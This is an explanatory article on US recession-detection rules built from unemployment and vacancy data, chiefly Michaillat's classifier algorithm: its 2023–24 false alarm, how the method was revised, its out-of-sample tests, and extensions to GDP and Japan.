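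This explains the Sahm rule's mistake better than the Michez rule's, because the Michez rule's use of vacancies was meant to guard against such cases. But vacancies were also falling, from an extraordinary high. Michaillat reports two vacancies per unemployed person in 2022 and one in 2024, a level he regards as full employment, so the labour market had gone from overheated to normal. Both rules measure how much conditions have changed over the past year, not their level, so they cannot distinguish such a return to normal from the start of a recession.

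The alarm had some basis, since industrial production also fell for parts of 2023 and 2024. Christina and David Romer, both members of the NBER's dating committee, proposed in 2020 that the committee define a recession as a rapidly growing shortfall from normal activity. The slowdown would not count as a recession under that definition because there was no shortfall.

### Two million rules and a 71% probability

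The choices in the Sahm and Michez rules, such as a three-month average and a 12-month low, are somewhat arbitrary. In the 2025 version of his study, Michaillat used a computer to generate 69,212 indicators by varying such choices. The indicators differ in how they smooth unemployment and vacancies, the period over which they look for lows and highs, whether they measure changes in points or in percentages, and how they weight the two series.

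A classifier signals a recession when its indicator crosses its threshold, and cannot signal another until the indicator has returned to zero. More than 2.3 million classifiers identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2021 with no false alarms. Michaillat kept seven that offered the best combinations of a short average delay and little variation in delay between recessions. Their average delay was 2.2 months.

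Using data for May 2025, the seven classifiers together gave a 71% probability that the US economy was in recession. The NBER has not announced a recession covering that month, and the 2026 version of the study treats all of 2025 as an expansion.

The 71% came largely from how the method calculated probabilities. Once a classifier signalled, the probability that the recession had begun was

P = Φ((months since the signal + μ)/σ)

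where μ is the classifier's average past delay and σ is the standard deviation of those delays. For a classifier with μ = 2.1 and σ = 1.8, this is 88% in the month of the signal and 99% two months later. The formula allows for uncertainty about when the recession started but not for the possibility that the signal is false. Five of the seven classifiers had signalled within the previous two years, and five-sevenths is 71%. The figure was therefore close to a count of classifiers that had already signalled, several of them probably because of the 2023–24 slowdown.

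### How the method changed after the error

Michaillat rebuilt the algorithm in the October 2026 version, which searches 95,832 indicators and gives each classifier two thresholds. The lower threshold is the highest level the indicator reached outside recessions, and the upper one is a level it reached in every recession. Crossing the lower threshold gives an early warning. The recession probability then rises, reaching 100% at the upper threshold, which gives the final warning. On data for 1929–2025, 1,028 classifiers make no errors.

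He also changed how the algorithm chooses among the classifiers. It compares 34 selection methods, each based on one or two of four criteria: how early the first warnings come, how early the final warnings come, how wide the gap between thresholds is, and how regularly the classifier behaves across recessions. It applies each method to data up to a cutoff date, then scores the resulting choice on the next episode. For a recession, the score is the sum of each month's shortfall from a 100% probability, with 100% counted as one month. A classifier that gives 0% for two months, 50% in the third and 100% afterwards scores 2.5. For 2023–24, the score is the sum of the false recession probabilities.

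The next table shows the methods that pick a single classifier. Its middle column averages six tests that contain recessions.

| Classifier chosen for | Missing probability per recession test, months | False probability in 2023–24, months |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest final warning | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Earliest first warning | 5.4 | 23.0 |
| Widest gap between thresholds | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Most regular behaviour | 6.2 | 1.7 |

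Choosing the classifier with the earliest warnings was a serious mistake, because it gave a recession probability close to 100% for almost the whole two years of the slowdown. Michaillat notes that economists usually design detection rules by selecting for early warnings. In the other three rows, the methods that detected recessions faster also gave stronger false alarms during the slowdown.

The earliest-final-warning method has the best average score over all seven tests, but the score gives a month of false alarm the same weight as a month of missed recession. If false alarms counted twice as much, averaging the three classifiers with the earliest final warnings would narrowly have the best average. Every test episode before the slowdown was a recession, so until then false alarms could not affect the ranking of methods.

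Michaillat then simulated how the algorithm would have performed since 1978, letting it learn only from earlier episodes.

| Onset | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
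| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| No recession | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

On average, the early warnings came 1.2 months after a recession began and 5.2 months before the NBER announced it. The final warnings, which came 1.5 months before the announcement on average, are a fairer comparison because the early warnings were only first hints, while the NBER's announcements are definitive. In February 1980, for example, the early warning was a probability of 7%. The probability did not pass 50% until May, a month before the announcement, and in the next recession it passed 50% only in the month of the announcement.

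The algorithm detected all six recessions but also indicated one with certainty in July 2024. Six of its seven final warnings were correct, but with so few cases, the true share of correct warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

After the slowdown, the algorithm replaced the classifier it had used since 1995. The new classifier's indicator had peaked at 0.47 points in the slowdown, below its upper threshold of 0.53, so the algorithm raised the lower threshold from 0.35 to 0.47. The new classifier therefore gives the slowdown a 0% probability of recession, but only because its training data include the slowdown. Only 0.06 points, equivalent to about 100,000 people in the US labour force, now separate the worst non-recession from certainty of a recession, so another unusual slowdown could easily cross the gap.

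### Many thousands of rules and fifteen recessions

Testing so many rules to find ones that fit 15 recessions risks overfitting, as the search for leading indicators did before 1990. The classifiers are also built from the same two data series, so their agreement adds little evidence.

In 2025, Michaillat answered this objection with a placebo test. He asked the algorithm to detect the deaths of 15 US first ladies between 1929 and 2021, which are as frequent as recessions but have nothing to do with the economy. It failed, and the standard deviation of its detection errors was more than 40 years. This shows that the search cannot fit arbitrary dates. But few people doubt that unemployment rises in recessions, and the test doesn't address the concern that the exact thresholds and averages suit past recessions better than they will suit the next one.

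Of the 5,797 classifiers with no errors up to 1977, only 34% still had none after the two recessions of the early 1980s. Most of the others failed because their indicators did not return to zero between the two recessions, so they could not signal the second. Nearly all the remaining classifiers stayed perfect through the next three recessions, but 21% of them failed in the pandemic and another 32% in the slowdown. A perfect record was therefore a much better guide to performance in ordinary recessions than in unusual episodes.

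Michaillat's best evidence comes from a classifier chosen on data up to 1977 and never changed. It detected all six later recessions, giving early warnings an average of one month after onset. Its only false alarm came during the slowdown, when its estimated recession probability peaked at 42%. But it took an average of 7.8 months after onset to signal a recession with certainty, and in three of the six recessions it did so only after the NBER's announcement.

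Even this test benefits from hindsight, because Michaillat knew the whole history when he designed it. He also uses a vacancy series that nobody had in 1977, because economists later reconstructed it from newspaper job advertisements. The 2024 false alarm is some of the most useful evidence in the study, because he reported it and changed the method in response. The revised method has not yet been tested on a new recession.

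### Extensions to GDP and Japan

Sikand and Zhang's GDP rules, from the 2025 version of the method, signal a recession about three months after it starts. They put the probability of recession near zero in 2022–25, when the labour-market rules gave a false alarm.

Such rules did less well when tested on later data. A rule chosen on data up to 2004 gave four false alarms over the next 21 years. It signalled the two recessions in that period an average of 5.5 months before they began, but at least part of that lead was luck, since one was the pandemic recession. Rules chosen on data up to 2014 did better, detecting the 2020 recession one month after it began, with no false alarms.

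Japan has more to gain from early detection, because its official dating institute takes an average of 26.5 months to announce that a recession has begun. The standard Sahm rule detects only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions since 1970, because unemployment moves much less there than in the United States. Sikand and Zhang searched for rules that also use job vacancies and chose six that detect all 11, with an average delay of 0.06 months.

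That delay describes the recessions used to choose the rules. The results were much less stable on later ones.

| Rules chosen on data up to | Later recessions | Average delay, months | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2004 | 3 | −3.9 | 1 |
| 1994 | 5 | 23.1 | 2 |

A negative delay means the signals came before the recession. When Sikand and Zhang left out the mild recession of 2012, the average delay in the original data rose to about two months, and the estimated probability of a recession in 2025 fell from nearly 100% to around 80%. A method that depends this much on one ambiguous recession is hard to rely on, and the official dates may not show for years whether it was right about 2025.

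### The gauges in late 2026

The main US gauges show no recession. EconoTimes reported on 4 December 2026 that the Sahm indicator was 0.00, as low as it can go. The four-week average of new unemployment claims was 194,000, its lowest in a year. Michaillat's current classifier gave a probability of 0% for every month from January to August 2026. In past recessions, its first warning came an average of three months after the recession began, so the August reading could not rule out a recession that had begun during the summer. The autumn unemployment and claims figures make that unlikely.
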